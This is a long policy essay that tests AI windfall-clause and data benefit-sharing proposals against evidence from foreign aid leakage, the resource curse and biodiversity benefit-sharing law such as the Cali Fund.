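A fund that collects billions can still fail if the money never reaches people, or reaches them in a form that does little good. O'Keefe and colleagues left most of this problem to whoever eventually distributes a windfall. Foreign aid provides far more evidence on it than biodiversity law does, because rich countries have given aid for more than sixty years and economists have traced some of the money to individual schools and villages.

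### Promises that donors did not keep

Since 1970 the United Nations has asked rich countries to give 0.7% of their national income in aid. In 2025 the 34 governments in the main donors' group gave 0.26%, or $174.3 billion, according to the OECD's *Preliminary official development assistance levels in 2025* (2026). Meeting the target would have taken about $470 billion. Only Denmark, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden exceeded the target. Poorer countries received less than the $174.3 billion, since donors spent $23 billion of it on refugees within their own borders.

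After adjustment for inflation and exchange rates, aid fell by 23.1% in 2025, the largest drop on record. American cuts accounted for three-quarters of the drop. According to the OECD's *ODA projections for 2026 and the near‑term* (2026), aid will probably fall by another 6.9% in 2026.

Governments made a more specific promise in 2022, when they agreed that developed countries should provide at least 20 billion dollars a year by 2025 for biodiversity in developing countries. Donors probably missed this target too, according to a stocktaking report for the Convention on Biological Diversity that Carbon Brief covered in October 2026. The size of the shortfall depends on what is counted. Countries' own reports add up to only 4.4 billion dollars a year for 2020 to 2023, while the OECD puts the average for 2023 to 2025 at about 16.1 billion. The periods differ, and the OECD includes projects in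 which biodiversity was a secondary aim. Money specifically for biodiversity came to 8.5 billion in 2024. An AI company could similarly make it hard to tell whether it had kept a pledge, for example by counting discounts on its own products and setting their value itself.

Both targets are political promises that nobody can enforce in court, so their record is a poor guide to how a binding contract such as a windfall clause would work. It is a better guide to how a global AI fund that relied on governments' goodwill would work.

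### Where the money goes missing

In the early 1990s, Uganda's government allocated public primary schools a yearly grant for books, chalk and other costs apart from wages. The grant was 2,500 shillings for each pupil in the first four grades and 4,000 for each older pupil. A school with 300 younger and 100 older pupils should have received 1.15 million shillings, but if it got the average share, it received about 150,000.

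*Local Capture* (Reinikka and Svensson, 2004) compared the records of 250 schools with what the government had released between 1991 and 1995. On average, schools received 13% of the money, and most received nothing. The treasury had sent the full amount and the district offices had received it, so the money was lost between the district offices and the schools. Local officials and politicians seem to have used much of it for allowances and to reward supporters. Most parents and teachers did not know that their school was entitled to a grant. Schools in better-off communities got a larger share, probably because they could put more pressure on officials.

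The grant was part of Uganda's national budget, so this is not a direct measure of how much aid goes missing. But aid that passes through the same offices faces the same risk, and researchers who repeated the survey elsewhere found similar losses:

| Country and money | Period | Schools surveyed | Share that did not reach schools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda, grant per pupil | 1991–1995 | 250 | 87% |
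| Tanzania, all funds except salaries | 1998 | 45 | 57% |
| Ghana, all funds except salaries | 1998 | 126 | 49% |
| Zambia, money that district officials could allocate as they wished | 2001 | 182 | About 75% |
| Zambia, fixed grant per school | 2001 | 182 | Small |

Zambia is the most useful comparison because the same schools were supposed to receive both kinds of money. The fixed grant mostly arrived. School officials understood the rule that set it, and anyone could work out what a school should get. The officials may also have been more alert than those in Uganda, since the Ugandan scandal was well known in the region by 2001.

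After the survey, Uganda's government began publishing its monthly transfers to each district in newspapers. *The Power of Information* (Reinikka and Svensson 2004) reports that the missing share fell from 80% in 1995 to less than 20% in 2001. The newspapers may not explain the whole drop, because Uganda also abolished most primary school fees in 1997 and many more people started to care about school funding. But a companion article by Reinikka and Svensson (2004) shows that head teachers closer to a newspaper outlet knew more about the grant and their schools claimed more of it, which a national policy change would not explain so easily.

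Elites in recipient countries can also capture aid. *Elite Capture of Foreign Aid* (Andersen, Johannesen and Rijkers, 2022) examined 22 countries that depended heavily on the World Bank, comparing the timing of the bank's payments with changes in residents' deposits abroad. When a country received aid worth 1% of its GDP, its residents' deposits in havens such as Switzerland and the Cayman Islands rose by 3.4% in the same quarter. Their deposits in places without the same secrecy, such as Germany and France, did not rise. Haven deposits averaged 2.2% of GDP, so the increase equals about 0.075% of GDP, or 7.5% of the aid.

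The researchers could not see who owned the accounts, so the deposits might have been earnings that local contractors on aid projects moved abroad. But deposits rose less where local firms did more of the work, which counts against this explanation. The 7.5% also leaves out anything that thieves spent at home or hid behind a shell company.

The estimate depends strongly on how much aid a country receives relative to the size of its economy. In a wider group of 46 countries, it falls to about 4%, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. In the seven most aid-dependent countries, it rises to about 15%. This is a reason for caution about any scheme that pays governments an equal amount per citizen, because the payment would be a much larger share of Burundi's economy than of Brazil's.

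### Many donors, few officials

Suppose a donor runs 5% of the aid projects in a country and hires the health ministry's best accountant. The donor's project gets all of the accountant's time, but other donors run 95% of the projects that must now deal with a weaker ministry. A donor that ran nearly every project would hesitate to do this, because its own projects would bear most of the harm.

In *Donor fragmentation and bureaucratic quality in aid recipients*, Knack and Rahman (2004) modelled this incentive and tested the model against ratings of government bureaucracies from 1982 to 2001. Ratings tended to decline where many donors each supplied a small share of the aid. They also declined more where less of the aid came through international organisations, which presumably care more about the success of other donors' projects. This is a correlation, and donors may set up separate projects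 because they distrust a government that is already getting worse. But separate meetings, accounts and reports for each donor could plausibly overburden a small ministry.

The average number of OECD governments giving aid to a recipient country rose from 9 in 1995 to 19 in 2013. If every large AI company set up its own foundation with its own application forms, recipient countries would have even more donors to deal with.

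### Money that stops, and money that replaces other money

Nurses need their wages every month, so a clinic suffers if it is well funded one year and loses that funding the next. Malawi gets about 60% of its health spending from outside the country. The OECD expects direct health aid to Malawi from donor governments to fall by 50.8% between 2024 and 2026. If all its outside funding fell by as much, the country would lose about 30% of its health spending in two years.

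Payments under a windfall clause could be even less steady. Under the illustrative brackets in the windfall report, a company whose profits fell from 2% of gross world product to 1% would owe about 96% less, because nearly all of its earlier payment was owed on profits above the 1% threshold.

Outside money may also replace what a government would have spent itself. If a government plans to spend 50 million dollars on clinics and a donor adds 20 million, the government can move 15 million of its own money elsewhere, and the clinics gain only 5 million. Economists call such aid fungible. In a 2010 article in *The Lancet*, Chunling Lu and colleagues estimated that governments cut their own health spending by at least 43 cents for each dollar of health aid they received. Other researchers disputed the estimate because the data were weak and a few outliers may have heavily influenced it.

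Replacement is not always harmful. A government that moves the 15 million to schools may know its country's needs better than the donor does. But if it moves the money to the army, the donor has in effect paid for soldiers, and auditors checking the clinics would find nothing wrong.

### Aid in the donor's interest

Donors have often required recipients to buy from companies in the donor's country, which is called tied aid. The usual source for the estimate that tying raises costs by 15% to 30% is a 1991 study for the OECD by Catrinus Jepma. At those rates, $100 million of tied aid buys goods that would have cost $77 million to $87 million on the open market. AI companies would also be tying aid if they paid part of what they owe in credits for their own services.

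Politics also affects who gets aid. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that a country's American aid rose by 59% on average when it held one of the rotating seats on the UN Security Council. Taking the seat makes a country's vote more valuable without changing how poor it is. The OECD reports that donor governments and EU institutions gave Ukraine $44.9 billion in 2025, compared with $28.1 billion for all the least developed countries together. Ukraine was at war and needed help badly, and about $20 billion of its total came through a loan scheme. Still, donors' concern for their own security surely explains part of the difference.

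### Does aid make countries grow?

Economists have argued for decades about whether aid raises economic growth. Comparing countries that get a lot of aid with those that get little doesn't answer the question, because donors often send money to countries that are already in trouble. A drought, for example, may both slow a country's growth and lead donors to send it more aid.

In 2000 Craig Burnside and David Dollar published an influential paper arguing that aid works where economic policy is good. Their data covered 51 countries in six four-year periods from 1970 to 1993 (Burnside and Dollar 2004, *Aid, Policies, and Growth*). In simplified form, they estimated the growth a country gains from extra aid as *a* + *b* × policy, where "policy" is a score for inflation, the government's budget and openness to trade. They found that *b* was positive, and that aid helped countries with good scores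 but did little for those with poor ones. Donors could therefore get more growth from the same money by directing it to countries with good scores.

Easterly, Levine and Roodman (2004), in *New data, new doubts*, filled gaps in the data and added the years up to 1997, and the result did not hold up. Their retest shows that the evidence was too fragile to justify sending money to some countries and withholding it from others, which is how a distributor would want to use it. The retest doesn't show that aid fails or that policy is irrelevant.

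Clemens, Radelet and colleagues (2005), in *Counting Chickens When They Hatch*, argued that earlier studies had looked for results at the wrong time. A new road may raise incomes within a few years, but a primary school cannot do much for growth until its pupils start work. They reanalysed data from the three most influential studies, allowing a more realistic delay between aid and growth. On average, increases in aid preceded modest increases in investment and growth in all three. The effect varied greatly between countries and shrank at high levels of aid.

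In 2014 David Roodman reproduced the estimates of Clemens and colleagues exactly, but his further tests raised doubts about them. Aid probably causes some growth on average, but the effect is too small and uneven for this kind of data to establish it conclusively. The possibility of diminishing returns matters most for AI proposals, because the sums proposed are much larger than most countries have ever received.

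### Bed nets, HIV drugs and cash

The evidence for some specific programmes is much stronger. In randomised trials, mostly in Africa, insecticide-treated bed nets reduced child deaths by about a sixth. *HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) found that adult death rates fell more in nine countries where the American HIV programme PEPFAR concentrated its money than in 18 others. The difference suggests that the programme prevented about 740,000 deaths between 2004 and 2008. The United States did not choose the nine countries at random, so this estimate is less secure than the one for bed nets.

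These programmes deliver something that managers can count and that doctors already know works. They resemble the ozone fund in this respect. A programme for "better governance" is much harder to run this way. Despite the success of health aid, the OECD projects that aid for malaria control will fall by up to 59.6% between 2024 and 2026.

Cash is a different approach because the donor does not have to know what each family needs. The largest test of how it affects a whole local economy covered 653 villages in western Kenya, with about 300,000 people. The charity GiveDirectly sent more than 10,500 poor households about $1,000 each, or about three-quarters of what such a household normally spent in a year. The money arrived by mobile phone in three payments over eight months. To qualify, a household had to live under a thatched roof, a simple sign of poverty that visitors can check.

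In *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), Egger, Haushofer and colleagues chose at random which villages received money. They gave it to one-third of the villages in some areas and two-thirds in others, to see whether it affected the neighbours. A year and a half after the payments began, households that had received nothing were spending 13% more than they otherwise would have. Recipients had bought more from local shops and mills, which then paid more in wages. Prices rose by only 0.1% on average.

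The researchers estimate that each dollar of cash raised the local economy's total income by about 2.50 dollars. This multiplier exceeds one because several people earn the same dollar in turn. Businesses could probably meet the extra demand because many had time to spare. The average business saw fewer than two customers an hour.

One of the five authors, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly and chairs its board, but the random assignment and large surveys make the results credible. A bigger concern is that the results may not hold at a larger scale. The payments came to more than 15% of the local economy over their busiest year, but less than 0.1% of Kenya's. Villagers could buy goods from the rest of the country, which helps keep prices down. If every household in Kenya received the money at once, shops might raise prices much more.

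The Windfall Trust sketched by O'Keefe and colleagues would pay everyone on Earth about 49 dollars a year in their 2060 example. An average household in the Kenyan villages, with 4.3 members, would get about 211 dollars a year and would need almost five years to receive as much as GiveDirectly paid. If the trust paid only the poorest billion people, each would get 488 dollars a year, or more than 2,000 for the same household. Paying everyone an equal share is simple and hard to dispute, but most of the money would go to people who need it less than the poorest billion do.

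Money paid directly to poor people can still be stolen. In 2023 GiveDirectly disclosed that it had lost about $900,000 meant for poor families in the Democratic Republic of the Congo to a fraud involving its own staff. To receive payments, people also need a phone or bank account and some way to prove who they are, and those without them are often among the poorest.

### The resource curse

If AI money went to governments, it might harm some countries the way oil has. In 1995 Jeffrey Sachs and Andrew Warner found that countries which relied heavily on natural resource exports in 1970 grew more slowly over the next two decades. Economists call this the resource curse and have several explanations for it. Foreign money can push up wages and the exchange rate until a country's factories can no longer sell abroad. A government funded by oil also has less need to tax its citizens, so it has less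 reason to listen to them. Politicians may put their effort into controlling the money instead of helping the economy produce more. Payments from an AI fund would also come from abroad, and they would arrive whether or not the government governed well.

But the simple claim that resources make countries poor has a measurement problem, because measuring resource exports as a share of GDP makes smaller economies look richer in resources. If two countries each export 10 billion dollars of oil, and one has an economy of 20 billion and the other of 200 billion, oil exports are 50% of GDP in the first and 5% in the second. In 2008 Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte instead used the estimated value of resources in the ground, and found that countries with more of them tended to grow faster. Their measure also has a flaw, because richer countries may search more thoroughly for minerals.

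Norway has also done well with oil, and Botswana with diamonds. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik argued in 2006 that resources slow growth mainly where institutions are weak and politicians can easily seize the income. Evidence from offshore accounts fits this view. Andersen and colleagues cite earlier research that estimated that 15% of oil income leaked into tax havens in countries with weak political institutions. This is twice Andersen and colleagues' main estimate for aid, and they think donors' monitoring may explain the difference.

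Xavier Sala-i-Martin and Arvind Subramanian proposed in 2003 that Nigeria give its oil income directly to citizens. The government would then have to tax the money back, and people might watch its spending more closely. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, though it already had working courts and tax offices. Direct payments would not stop the exchange rate from rising, since people can spend foreign money just as a government can.

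### How a distributor could reduce the losses

A distributor could make payments predictable by saving most of what it receives in good years. If it invested a single windfall of 488 billion dollars and spent 3% a year, it could pay out about 14.6 billion annually for as long as its investments earned 3% after inflation. But people who are poor now would have to wait while most of the money stayed invested.

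Sending money through fewer channels would spare small ministries some paperwork, but a country that relies on one donor is in trouble if that donor leaves. Many companies could instead pay into a single fund that deals with each country through one office. The ozone fund worked roughly like this.

Zambia's school grants suggest that fixed rules are safer than discretion, and a good rule is one that a head teacher can check. The interim formula for the Cali Fund would at least set each country's share in advance, but not how much of that share a village should receive.

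Publishing the amounts helped in Uganda, but people cannot always detect theft even when they know the budget. In an experiment published in 2007, Benjamin Olken studied road building in more than 600 Indonesian villages. Engineers dug up samples of the new roads to estimate their actual cost. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about 8 percentage points. Inviting more villagers to meetings about the project made little difference on average, perhaps because villagers cannot easily tell from a road's surface how much gravel it contains.

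A distributor also has to decide whether to pay governments or families. Paying a government respects its right to set priorities, but gives its officials the first chance to steal the money. Paying families bypasses those officials and lets people choose how to spend the money, so it is probably the better default for raising incomes. But families cannot use individual payments to build a power grid or a disease laboratory, and a country that wants its own AI industry would need both electricity and public institutions. To fund these, a distributor would have to work with the government and pay for audits.

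## Do AI developers owe a share for the data they use?

Whoever distributes a windfall can choose to give it to governments or families because neither has an earlier claim to the money. Biodiversity law leaves less choice. Ethiopia can demand a royalty without showing that it is poor or will spend the money well, because a company used an Ethiopian plant and agreed to pay for it. A windfall clause would also create a binding debt, but only if a company chose to sign it. If none does, people in poor countries have no legal right to the money.

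Some people would call payments by AI developers a public duty, something between a debt and a gift. HUGO's ethics committee took roughly this view of profits from genetics. Such a duty could justify a tax, but it doesn't settle who should receive the money, and nobody could sue a company over it without a new law.

A provider has a stronger claim to a share. AI has providers only if developers used something that other people were entitled to withhold. The obvious candidate is training data (the text, pictures and recordings that models learn from).

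### Nine dollars for a novel

The people who made the data contributed something developers need, and most of them never agreed to its use in training. Someone who answers gardening questions on a forum expects gardeners to read the answers, but probably doesn't expect a company to use them to build a product that replaces the forum. Developers also had no substitute for human writing as a whole, whereas a food company can buy American teff instead of Ethiopian. Developers now also train on text generated by other models, but those models learned from human writing first.

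However, a developer can do without any one writer's work. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens. A novel of 100,000 words is about 133,000 tokens, or nine billionths of the total. If Meta set aside 1 billion dollars a year for everyone in the data and divided the money by length of text, the novelist would get about 9 dollars a year. The author of a 200-word product review would get less than 2 cents. Finding each person and checking who owns the rights would cost far more than the payment.

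This is a good argument against individual payments but a weaker one against a collective claim. Radio stations pay for music through collecting societies, which divide much of the money using samples and estimates. A similar body could collect payments for text, though someone would have to decide how much to pay for different kinds of writing, such as poetry and advertising.

Another objection is that copying takes nothing away, since the forum answer is still there after a developer downloads it. But a botanist who takes a handful of seeds does not deprive Ethiopia of the plant either, and the Convention on Biological Diversity requires consent. Its rules give countries a share of the gain whether or not they suffer a loss. Some writers and artists do lose work to models trained on what they made.

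### When a model learns from genomes

AI benefit-sharing proposals and biodiversity law overlap in the case of AI models that learn from gene and protein sequences and then propose new ones. A country that supplied the organisms those sequences came from already looks like a provider under biodiversity law.

A country can receive nothing from the commercial use of a genetic sequence even when the sequence's origin is known. *"Just" Sharing* (Bagley 2022) describes how the American company Regeneron developed an Ebola drug partly from the sequence of a virus that had infected a survivor of the 2014 outbreak in Guinea. A German institute had put the sequence in a public database without conditions. The institute supplied the physical virus only to those who agreed to negotiate benefits with Guinea if they used it commercially, but Regeneron needed only the sequence. It owed Guinea neither money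 nor cheaper doses. Guinea would have had a weak case anyway, because it had no benefit-sharing law and the United States is not a party to the treaties.

American officials later agreed to give the Congolese government the drug for free during new outbreaks. Patients benefited, but African countries still depended on American goodwill for a drug that relied on African sequences.

Everyone knew which virus Regeneron had used, but it may be impossible to say which data an AI model has drawn on. *Access and benefit sharing biological materials for machines* (Lawson, Englezos and Rourke, 2025) identifies three points at which a country's data can matter. Developers first train a model on some data, adjusting its internal numbers, or weights, to improve its predictions. They then test the model on other data. Later, a user gives the finished model new data to analyse, such as the genome of a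 crop pathogen.

Training is the hardest of these to trace. Each sequence changes many weights slightly, later sequences change the same weights again, and the finished model contains no record of which sequence caused which change.

Suppose a model learns from heat-resistant enzymes found in hot springs in ten countries, then designs an enzyme for washing powder that matches none of them. If the developers remove any one country's enzymes, such as Kenya's, and train the model again, it may do just as well, because it can learn the same thing from the other nine countries' enzymes. But the model could not have designed the new enzyme if the developers had removed the data from all ten countries.

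Game theorists have a standard way to divide such a gain, called the Shapley value. It considers every order in which the countries could join and credits each country with the average amount it adds when it joins. If the enzymes from any one of the ten countries are enough and the product earns $100,000, the first country to join adds the full $100,000 and the others add nothing. Each country comes first in a tenth of the orders, so each gets $10,000. That seems fair, but an exact calculation could require a separate model for every combination of countries. Ten countries have 1,024 combinations (counting the one with no countries), and thirty have more than a billion. Researchers have approximations that need less computation, but a country that received little would have good reason to dispute them.

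Lawson and colleagues suggest that explainability, a set of methods for showing how a model reached a result, might partly solve the problem. Some models are simple enough for people to follow. For others, researchers can estimate afterwards which inputs mattered most. A country whose data had more influence could then receive a larger share. But most of the powerful models are very hard to explain.

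Without such explanations, companies and data owners would have to base contracts on guesses, and every owner would have a reason to claim a broad share of the results. Some contracts would also restrict how the results could be used later. Nobody would develop a product if too many owners could block it, a problem known as the tragedy of the anticommons. Much of the data also has no identifiable owner to negotiate with, because scientists published it without restrictions.

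Lawson and colleagues did not test any models, and they call their scenarios speculative. Their argument about contracts mainly concerns biological information outside the shared funds for DSI. It is still a strong argument against applying the Nagoya Protocol's system of separate contracts to AI training.

### Does the Cali Fund cover AI companies?

The Cali Fund does not need to trace sequences, and its terms cover at least some AI companies. The Convention on Biological Diversity's 2024 decision lists the sectors that may benefit from digital sequence information (DSI), and one of them is information, scientific and technical services related to DSI, "including artificial intelligence".

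A large company that trains a protein model on public sequences clearly uses digital sequence information and should pay. It is less clear whether the maker of a general chatbot should. The chatbot's training data probably include some sequences, and biologists may use it to design experiments, so the answer depends on what counts as "indirect" use, which is unsettled.

A lot of money depends on that definition. Nvidia helps build a large genetic dataset for AI training and sells chips to companies that train biological models. Its annual profit is about 261 billion dollars and its revenue is higher, so if it counted as a user, it would owe more than 261 million dollars a year even at 0.1% of revenue. That payment alone would be enough to start payouts from the fund under the draft interim rules.

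The exemption for universities creates another difficulty. A university could train a model on sequences from fifty countries and release it for free. A drug company could then use the model without downloading any sequences, and would owe money only if using the model counted as indirect use of the sequences.

It is also hard to find out who trained on what. According to Third World Network's *Access to Digital Sequence Information DSI*, the databases allow anonymous access, do not check for the provider's consent and give rights holders no power to audit the use of their data. Under the 2024 decision, organisations that publish sequences through databases, tools or models should tell users about the fund and require the country of origin to be stated where it is known. This would improve the records for new sequences but not reveal which companies had used them.

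One AI developer has paid into the fund. TierraViva AI (2025), a British start-up that uses sequences from public databases, told UN officials that it was too small to owe anything but was giving 1,000 dollars to show its commitment. It promised to give more as it grows. Its payment was 14% of the fund's receipts as of October 2026, based on the amounts reported in The Straits Times' *Why is landmark UN biodiversity fund nearly empty?* (2026). None of the fund's three contributors was a large AI company.

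### Companies that ask first

A developer that collects its own genetic sequences can get consent before it trains a model. The London company Basecamp Research (2024) announced an agreement with Cameroon under which it will pay royalties when its AI models use Cameroonian sequences to design proteins. It also promised training, laboratory equipment and money for research in the country. Four communities initially agreed to let the company take samples, and the arrangement took nearly two years to set up.

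Basecamp said it had paid its first royalties to 37 communities and organisations in 13 countries. It did not publish the amounts or explain how it measures a model's use of one country's data. The company says it links every data point to a landowner's consent and a benefit-sharing agreement, so it should know which data went into a model. It is much harder to know which data influenced a particular result. Basecamp could pay partners by how much data they supplied, but then a country that supplied data on thousands of ordinary bacteria would earn more than one that supplied data on a single remarkable microbe.

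The founders give a commercial reason for collecting new data. In *Feeding the machine*, Vince and Gowers (2024) write that half of the microbial genomes in public databases come from 12 species, and that the records often leave out the environment where an organism lived. They have an interest in criticising public data because they sell products based on data they collect themselves. Still, if they are right, a country with unusual organisms has something that developers cannot download, which gives it bargaining power as long as the sequences stay private.

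By September 2026, Basecamp Research (2026) was collecting data through partnerships in more than 30 countries and had raised another 140 million dollars from investors including Nvidia and Anthropic's Anthology Fund. That sum is more than two and a half times what the Nagoya Protocol's members have reported receiving, but it pays for AI models and drug development, and the providers' royalties depend on later sales. The company's medicines had not yet reached clinical trials, so royalties on them could take as long to arrive as those on any other drug.

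Variant Bio, an American company that studies human DNA, has a simpler rule. According to MedicalBrief, a South African news site, the communities that take part will share 4% of its revenue, and 4% of its equity if someone buys the company or it goes public. If a buyer paid 500 million dollars for all the shares, the communities would get 20 million. The equity matters because investors may value a biotechnology company highly years before it sells anything.

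Nobody has to work out whose genes led to which drug, although the communities still have to divide the money. Wits University's *Academic-industry partnership co-creates a new model for sharing the benefits* (2026) describes a South African arrangement in which community representatives, not the researchers, choose which organisations receive funding. The Convention does not cover human genetic material, so these arrangements do not depend on it.

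### Licences for languages

Some communities have attached similar conditions to recordings and texts. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, collected about 300 hours of speech from some 2,500 people in 2018 to build speech recognition for the Māori language. Its licence is named after *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and treats the broadcaster as the data's guardian, not its owner. Outsiders must ask permission, and Te Hiku can refuse uses that would not benefit Māori people. The permission requirement is close to prior informed consent, and the licence is more about control than money.

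The Nwulite Obodo licence, which researchers at the University of Pretoria developed for African datasets, is more open. People in Africa and other developing countries can use the data on terms similar to an ordinary open licence. Commercial users in richer countries are supposed to give back money or another benefit, such as training. There appears to be no public count of the datasets under this licence or of the benefits they have brought in, and neither licence seems to have been tested in court.

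Both licences, like a contract over a plant, bind only the people who accept their terms. OpenAI trained Whisper, a speech recognition system it released in 2022, on nearly 1,400 hours of audio labelled as Māori. That is more than four times what Te Hiku had collected in 2018. Te Hiku's staff criticised OpenAI, but their licence did not cover recordings OpenAI found elsewhere on the internet.

Publishers and authors have received far more. News Corp's 2024 agreement with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books. The authors had a clear legal right and could sue in the country where the company operates.

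The settlement is weak evidence that developers owe money for training, though, because the judge had already ruled that training on the books was lawful. The judge had found it unlawful to download them from pirate sites to build a permanent library. The settlement also covered only books registered with the US Copyright Office, so it excluded many foreign authors.

### Whom would a data claim leave out?

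If developers paid people according to how much data they contributed, most of the money would go to rich countries. English makes up more than 40% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that many developers have used, and Swahili roughly 0.01%. If $1 billion were split this way, English speakers would get over $400 million and Swahili speakers about $100,000, or around a tenth of a cent per speaker. Vince and Gowers report a similar imbalance in genetic sequence data, with most samples coming from the United States, Europe and China. People who have never been online would receive almost nothing, even if AI later took their jobs.

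A fund could instead divide the money equally or by need. Companies would still be charged for using the data, but payments would no longer depend on who supplied it. A reasonable argument for this is that developers owe something to everyone, because human writing as a whole made the models possible and nobody can tell whose writing mattered. Payments could also start now, long before any company earned a windfall. But no existing law recognises such a debt, so governments would have to create it, and they would face much the same opposition as they would to a tax.

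Narrower claims are more practical. A country with unsequenced microbes, or a community with rare recordings, can set conditions before releasing them, and the income might pay for a laboratory or for software in a neglected language. This bargaining power mostly disappears once the data are public, and people who have no data that developers want lack it from the start.

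## Which known failures did the AI proposals risk repeating?

A few writers have compared AI with the rules on genetic resources, but none appears to have tested the windfall clause against the record of those rules. Wiaterek and Snoeij discussed that record in only one sentence. *International AI Institutions* listed the ABS Clearing-House as a neglected example and mentioned a "Fair and Equitable Benefit Sharing Model" for AI that the researcher Sumaya Nur Adan was then developing. The name resembles the Convention on Biological Diversity's call for the "fair and equitable sharing" of benefits.

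The writer Jim Thomas makes the most direct comparison in *Large Looting Models*, arguing that developers who train models on public genetic sequences are continuing biopiracy in a new form. He also thinks the decision behind the Cali Fund may be the first UN decision to recognise that AI companies should pay for training data. His comparison is about data, however, and a windfall clause shares a company's profits regardless of what data it used.

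When O'Keefe and colleagues wrote in 2020, Merck's contract with INBio, the disputes over hoodia and teff, and the collapse of the Plant Treaty talks were already on record. The Cali Fund did not yet exist, and the Nagoya Protocol's members had not yet reported what they earned.

### Payment that waits for a rare success

Merck never brought a drug from INBio's samples to market, so INBio never received a royalty. A windfall clause could end the same way, since a company owes large sums only after it earns more than any company in history has. O'Keefe and colleagues answer the objection that this will never happen by saying that they designed the clause for an unlikely case and that other policies should deal with the likelier ones. That is a reasonable defence of the clause as one tool among several, but a health ministry cannot plan a budget around such uncertain payments.

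Uncertainty made contracts over plants harder to agree on, but it makes a windfall clause easier to agree on because a company will promise more if it doubts that it will ever have to pay.

O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company with a better chance of a windfall could promise less, so that signing has a similar expected cost for everyone. If one company had a 1% chance and another a 10% chance, the second would promise a tenth as much. This treats the signatories evenly, but the company most likely to pay would have promised the least.

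A contract can reduce the risk by requiring some payment early, as Ethiopia's did with 50,000 dollars upfront. The clause's 1% bracket does this to a small extent, but in 2018 it would have applied to only one company in the world.

Giving away shares solves more of the problem because shares have value before any windfall. In October 2026, Anthropic pledged 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public*). The investor Peter Diamandis (2026) writes in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* that the pledge needed stockholders' approval. He cites reports that valued the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion, which would make the 5% worth $75 billion to $100 billion.

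Anthropic's board can choose to add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. That could make the fund much larger if the company became extremely successful, but the board has no obligation to do it. A windfall clause, by contrast, provides little money now but a binding claim on extreme success. Diamandis presents Anthropic's pledge as a way to give ordinary Americans a stake in AI, and the terms he describes reserve nothing for poorer countries.

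### Payers who can say no

The Cali Fund shows how little money a voluntary scheme can raise. Makowska Curran (2026) estimated that the fund could raise about 0.9 billion dollars a year with realistic voluntary participation, and 3.6 billion if every eligible company paid. By October 2026 it had received less than 0.001% of the lower figure.

O'Keefe and colleagues think companies would have good reasons to sign a windfall clause. A signatory might attract customers, avoid harsher taxes and find it easier to recruit. They cite a study in which companies with a strong reputation for social responsibility paid 38% lower wages than those with a poor one. The company would gain these advantages as soon as it signed, whereas any large payment would come much later.

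The Cali Fund's supporters also hoped that companies would pay for the sake of their reputations, and almost none did. But that fund asks for money now, so its failure is only weak evidence that companies would refuse to sign a promise about the distant future. Keeping the promise would be harder than signing it. OpenAI, for example, removed its profit cap when investors wanted it gone, before the company had earned a windfall.

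A windfall clause would offer better protection than OpenAI's cap did, because an outside distributor would hold a contract that the company could not cancel alone. Companies could still refuse to sign, but those that signed could not decide each year whether to pay, as they can under the Cali Fund.

Proposals that rely on governments have less protection. Dennis and colleagues suggest a global fund that would take money from leading AI states as well as companies. At the Yerevan biodiversity conference, some large economies wanted more countries to share the cost of protecting nature, but according to Carbon Brief, countries agreed only that possible new donors could "signal interest" in confidential talks before the next conference.

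### What triggers a payment

Biodiversity negotiators have spent years arguing over whether a sequence counts as a genetic resource and what "indirect use" means. The windfall clause avoids these arguments because it depends only on a company's total profit and the size of the world economy.

Schemes that charge AI companies for data would revive the arguments. Thomas cites a rough calculation that six large AI companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Salesforce, should have paid the Cali Fund a combined 1.5 to 3.74 billion dollars for 2024. Salesforce mainly sells customer-management software, but its researchers have also built a model that designs proteins. The company's lawyers would surely object to a charge on its whole business based on one research project.

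### One company, two formulas

Suppose a company uses sequence data, works in one of the Cali Fund's listed industries, and earns a profit of 50 billion dollars on revenue of 200 billion. Its requested contribution to the fund would be 500 million dollars at the profit rate, or 200 million at the revenue rate. It would owe nothing under the illustrative windfall formula, because if gross world product is about 120 trillion dollars, payments start only when profits pass 120 billion.

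The comparison changes as the company grows. These figures assume the same GWP, and that profit stays at a quarter of revenue:

| Annual profit | Cali Fund, 1% of profit | Cali Fund, 0.1% of revenue | Illustrative windfall formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | $500 million | $200 million | $0 |
| $200 billion | $2 billion | $800 million | $800 million |
| $1.2 trillion | $12 billion | $4.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
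| $2.4 trillion | $24 billion | $9.6 billion | $250.8 billion |

At 1% of profit, the Cali Fund requests more than a company would owe under the windfall formula until the company's profits slightly exceed 1% of GWP. With profits of 2% of GWP, a company would owe more than ten times as much under the windfall formula as the Cali Fund would request.

The Cali Fund could collect money now because its threshold is low. A company can exceed the size limits in the fund's *2025 annual narrative progress report* (2026) with sales just over 50 million dollars and profit just over 5 million. Makowska Curran counts 21,690 eligible companies in 100 countries. The fund could collect from many companies, but it has to persuade thousands of boards, most of which have never heard of it. A company that just passes both limits would owe about 50,000 dollars, while one just below them would owe nothing.

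Almost every company falls below the windfall threshold, which creates no such jump. The threshold also rises with the world economy. If all prices doubled, thousands more companies would pass the Cali Fund's fixed limits without growing in real terms, but none would move closer to the windfall threshold.

However, the high threshold has a serious drawback, because the clause goes untested until a company reaches it. The Cali Fund's supporters learned within two years that companies would not pay. A windfall clause could appear successful for decades and then fail the first time anyone tried to collect a large sum.

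### Ways around the contract

Ethiopia's teff contract failed partly because the Dutch company's directors had other companies that had not signed it. O'Keefe and colleagues guard against such evasion by applying their windfall clause to the combined profits of the corporate group.

Employees can also leave and start a new company. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example, and a windfall clause signed by OpenAI would not have bound Anthropic. No reasonable contract could stop employees from doing this, so a clause with only one or two signatories might not bind the company that eventually earns the windfall.

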